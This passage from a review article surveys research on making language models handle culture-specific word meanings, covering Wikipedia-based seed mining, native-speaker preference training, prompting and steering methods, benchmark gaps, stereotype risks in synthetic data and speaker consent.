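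Selecting the cultural samples barely helped and made the model worse at mathematics. Adding labels looks much better. It raised the NormAd score when the models answered directly, but lowered it from 68.6% to 64.7% when they reasoned in writing first. This may be because the model trained with labels had learned to write them, including the country, before its answer. That would work like a short piece of reasoning, which helps less when the model already reasons.

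The labels also recorded each sample's subject, task, place and language, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the cultural label. The researchers report a single run of each experiment. None of the five tests measures word senses, and translated English prompts probably contain few local senses for a label to highlight.

### Finding concepts that don't line up

A model asked to write about Chinese culture will probably write about dragon dances and red envelopes, so researchers generating synthetic data give it more specific topics, called seeds. *C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for seeds by comparing embeddings across languages. The word *mathematics* should have a similar embedding in every language, but the embedding of Chinese *jiānghú*, a social world in old China with its own moral code, should be far from those of words in other languages because they have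 no close match.

The method has five steps:

1. Take a million Wikipedia entries each in Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish, and three million in English. Discard entries for things like dates and measurements.
2. Use a multilingual encoder to turn each entry's title and first paragraph into an embedding, then group similar entries within each language.
3. In each group, keep the entries that are close to their five nearest neighbours and whose paragraphs are related to each other. This removes oddities and bare lists.
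4. Pool the remaining entries from all six languages and group them again. Keep a group if it has at least five entries and more than 80% of them are in one language.
5. Give the most central entries in each of these groups to a large model, Qwen3-235B, which writes questions and answers about them.

Zeng and colleagues trained two models on 50,000 of these questions and answers. They also trained the larger one, Qwen3 32B from 2025, on questions generated from other seeds.

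| Seeds | CulturalBench-Hard | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 44.6% | 82.6% |
| Random Wikipedia entries | 43.3% | 81.1% |
| Entries left after step 3 | 44.8% | 83.4% |
| Full method | 47.0% | 85.8% |

Training on generated questions about random entries made the model slightly worse, so the choice of seeds seems to matter. The smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, improved from 34.8% to 40.8% on CulturalBench-Hard, which tests knowledge of different cultures. But training it on CultureBank, an existing collection drawn from online communities, gave 40.1%, or about eight fewer correct answers out of 1,228.

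The method also raised scores on SAGE, the benchmark with questions about concepts like *yuan*, but these results are hard to interpret. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 93% before extra training, far above GPT-4o's roughly 40% in the original tests. Zeng and colleagues may have used the version of SAGE with detailed explanations in the prompt, which could explain the gap.

### Is it culture or a lack of data?

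A group of entries may all be in one language because the concept has no counterpart elsewhere, or because only one Wikipedia covers the topic, as with minor local railway stations. The encoder may also have trained on too little text in that language to match its words with anything.

Lack of text is probably not the main reason in these six languages, which all have large Wikipedias. In all six, professional linguists also rated the seeds as more culturally specific than entries from CultureAtlas, an earlier collection. As further evidence, Zeng and colleagues report that the seeds' embeddings change more than other entries' do after translation into English. This is partly circular, since the method picked the seeds because their embeddings stood apart.

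Chinese and Japanese produced the most seeds, which the researchers attribute to cultural distance. But an encoder may also be worse at matching Chinese or Japanese text with European text on any subject, in which case some of the extra seeds wouldn't reflect cultural differences.

The problem would be worse in a language like Lingala. A simple check is to run the method on words such as "seven" and "water". If the Lingala word for "seven" ends up in its own group, the encoder represents Lingala poorly. Researchers could also train several encoders, each on less French than the last, and count how many ordinary concepts start to look uniquely French.

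A more basic limitation of C-Mining is that it can find only concepts that the encoder has kept separate. If an encoder had already merged Lingala *malamu* with "good" and lost the sense of proper behaviour towards others, the word would align closely with its translations and the method would skip it. C-Mining is therefore least likely to find the words that models oversimplify most.

### Training on speakers' preferences

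CARE relies on native speakers instead. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators rated about 31,700 answers from nine models on a scale from 1 to 10. For each question, Guo and colleagues paired the best answer with the worst and trained smaller models to prefer the better one. They then tested these models on 150 new questions per culture, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native speakers.

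Average scores rose for all four models on all three cultures, by a mean of 0.38 points. The category closest to word meaning, which covers language, proverbs and slang, improved by only 0.17 points.

| Model | Chinese, before and after | Arabic, before and after | Japanese, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.72, 5.17 | 3.28, 3.57 | 2.33, 2.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.03, 3.69 | 2.07, 2.36 | 1.97, 1.67 |
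| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.37, 7.53 | 2.84, 3.35 | 2.37, 1.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.43, 2.20 | 1.34, 1.40 | 1.20, 1.23 |

Each score in the table comes from only 30 questions, so the small changes could be noise. The questions also seem to cover fairly obscure expressions, since speakers knew only 20% of the Arabic answers and 23% of the Japanese ones. The scores may therefore reveal little about how a model interprets everyday words.

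Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before preference data can help. The Japanese results fit this conclusion. CARE training lowered the ordinary Llama's score on language, proverbs and slang, but raised the Swallow version's from 4.6 to 5.4, a much smaller gain than the Japanese training had produced. The conclusion makes sense because training a model to choose the better of two answers should work best if it can already produce something like the better one.

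### Using what a model already knows

If a model has already learned a local meaning, a prompt may be enough to bring it out. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green".

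They then tested seven models from 2024 on questions with one local and one American answer. Models usually chose the local answer at least ten percentage points more often when the question was in English and named the country than when it was in the local language and did not name the country. Some of this gap may exist because the models are worse at Turkish or Bengali than at English. Adding one local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a city, greatly reduced the gap.

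Prompting takes almost no effort and sometimes works better than training. In the CARE tests, a role-play prompt raised Qwen 2.5 7B's average score on Chinese culture from 7.3 to 7.9, while training on preferences raised it to 7.6. But the same kind of prompt lowered Gemma's score on Arab culture from 5.3 to 4.1. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) points out that prompts also work less well for cultures that a model has barely learned about.

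Another option is to train a model to respond to cultural clues in the text. *CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this by adding a small set of trainable numbers to a model and leaving the rest unchanged. Its training examples pair a local item with a Western one, such as *sikhye*, a Korean rice drink, and espresso. Each pair appears in two sentences. The model learns to prefer *sikhye* when the sentence is about a typical Korean dessert drink, and to have no preference when it only mentions someone drinking at home alone. By contrast, CultureSteer, the method for matching a group's word associations, needs the user to select a culture.

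To compare two items, Lee and colleagues used the score

score = ln P(item given sentence) − ln P(item without any sentence)

The second term corrects for how common each item is, so espresso gets no advantage just because the model has seen it more often. CoCoA was tested on CAMeL and Camellia, the collections of Arab, Asian and Western items such as names and dishes, using items and sentences that were absent from training. Across four models and ten languages, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the Western item fell from 43% to 24% when the sentence called for a local one. In neutral sentences, the share averaged 50.2%, against a target of 50%.

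Despite that average, some models still favored one culture's items. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the local item in 64% of neutral Vietnamese pairs, while Mistral 7B preferred the Western one in 59% of neutral Korean pairs. Even so, CoCoA did better than an older method that treats every preference as a bias. In Korean, that method made Llama prefer local items almost equally often whether or not the sentence mentioned Korea.

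CoCoA has by far the largest measured effect of these remedies, but it targets a narrower problem. It teaches a model which item fits a sentence that explicitly mentions the culture. A model could learn to rank *makloube* above lasagna for an Arab lunch and still read the word as "flipped" in a sentence about someone's grandmother.

### What do the benchmarks reward?

Nearly all these results come from tests of facts, customs or preferences. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 375 papers on culture and language technology and sorts them by the ability they address. More than 100 papers contribute datasets about cultural knowledge, but fewer than 20 try to improve that knowledge in models. Choosing the right sense of a word is not among the survey's nine abilities, though translation and appropriate language use come close. This is partly because the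 survey excludes research that only studies how cultures use the same words differently.

Chakraborty and colleagues recommend that researchers put more effort into improving systems and less into new datasets. This is reasonable for cultural knowledge, but word senses still lack good tests. Translated English tests aren't a good substitute, because they can carry over foreign assumptions about what counts as common knowledge, according to *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026).

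Knowing facts about a culture also differs from using its language well. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025), models given web search results scored higher on multiple-choice questions about culture, but human evaluators didn't think their writing showed any more familiarity with the culture.

A better test of curation might use *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which covers 18 languages and dialects. Native speakers chose more than 100 idioms for each, and a model must classify each idiom's use in a sentence or conversation as literal or figurative. If training on C-Mining's questions or CARE's preferences improved accuracy on this task, that would be much better evidence that curation helps with meaning. The literal examples would also show whether a model had begun to mislabel literal uses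 as figurative.

### When cultural emphasis becomes a stereotype

Drawing attention to culture can make a model's writing more predictable. When Veselovsky and colleagues named the country in prompts for short stories, the stories became more alike, especially with the Gemma 2 models, and a judge model rated them as more stereotypical. The similarity of GPT-4o's stories changed only slightly. Veselovsky and colleagues also compared prompts with and without the country to calculate a direction, which they added to the model's embeddings. This made the stories local and kept them about as varied as before. The Google study likewise found that search results increased the risk of stereotyped judgements.

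Synthetic data can have the same problem even when the content is flattering. *AfriStereo* (2025) describes using a model to write positive alternatives to African stereotypes. One of them, "Fulani herders are patient, resilient caretakers of the land", still describes a whole group as if its members were all the same.

Models don't always oversimplify cultural meanings. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), native speakers reviewed 30 statements about weddings and death that a model had produced for four countries. They judged that most were not overgeneralised or stereotyped, although the sample was very small.

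A generator can also pass on its own misreadings, such as taking *malamu* to mean only "good". *CultureSynth* (2025) and C-Mining give the generator a reliable source, which helps. But an encyclopedia entry explains a concept, whereas people learn much of a word's meaning from how others use it. Having native speakers review every sentence, as Shuvo did, is safer but takes much longer.

### Who decides what a word means?

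Synthetic data appeals to developers because it is cheaper. Zeng and colleagues estimate that finding seeds among a million entries costs about $11 with C-Mining, $1,750 with GPT-4o and more than $50,000 with human workers. These figures exclude the cost of writing and checking the questions. The human estimate also assumes that people read all million entries, though they could collect a few thousand good examples without doing so.

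A small team of speakers is affordable, but its members may not be typical. For example, only two people rated the answers about Arab culture for CARE. International students wrote some of the questions after searching social media for phrases such as "culture shock", a method that favours customs that seem surprising abroad. A second group of raters mostly agreed with the first, but a few educated speakers can agree and still miss how people talk in a village or a different country.

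Consent also differs between the four methods. Commissioned speakers can agree to how a developer will use their sentences, ask for payment and refuse to explain a word that their community considers private. People whose forum posts are collected as native text usually get no such choice. In a small language, a few families may have written much of what is online, so removing names may not be enough to protect them.

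Some words have no single authentic sense. Swedish speakers disagreed about whether *rättvis* matches English *fair*, and a dataset with only one correct answer would mark some of them wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that using a language or country to represent a culture can make the culture look fixed and uniform. A dataset could instead record how many speakers accept each sense, along with their region and age. That would require dozens of speakers per word, so developers would have to start with the words that models most often get wrong.
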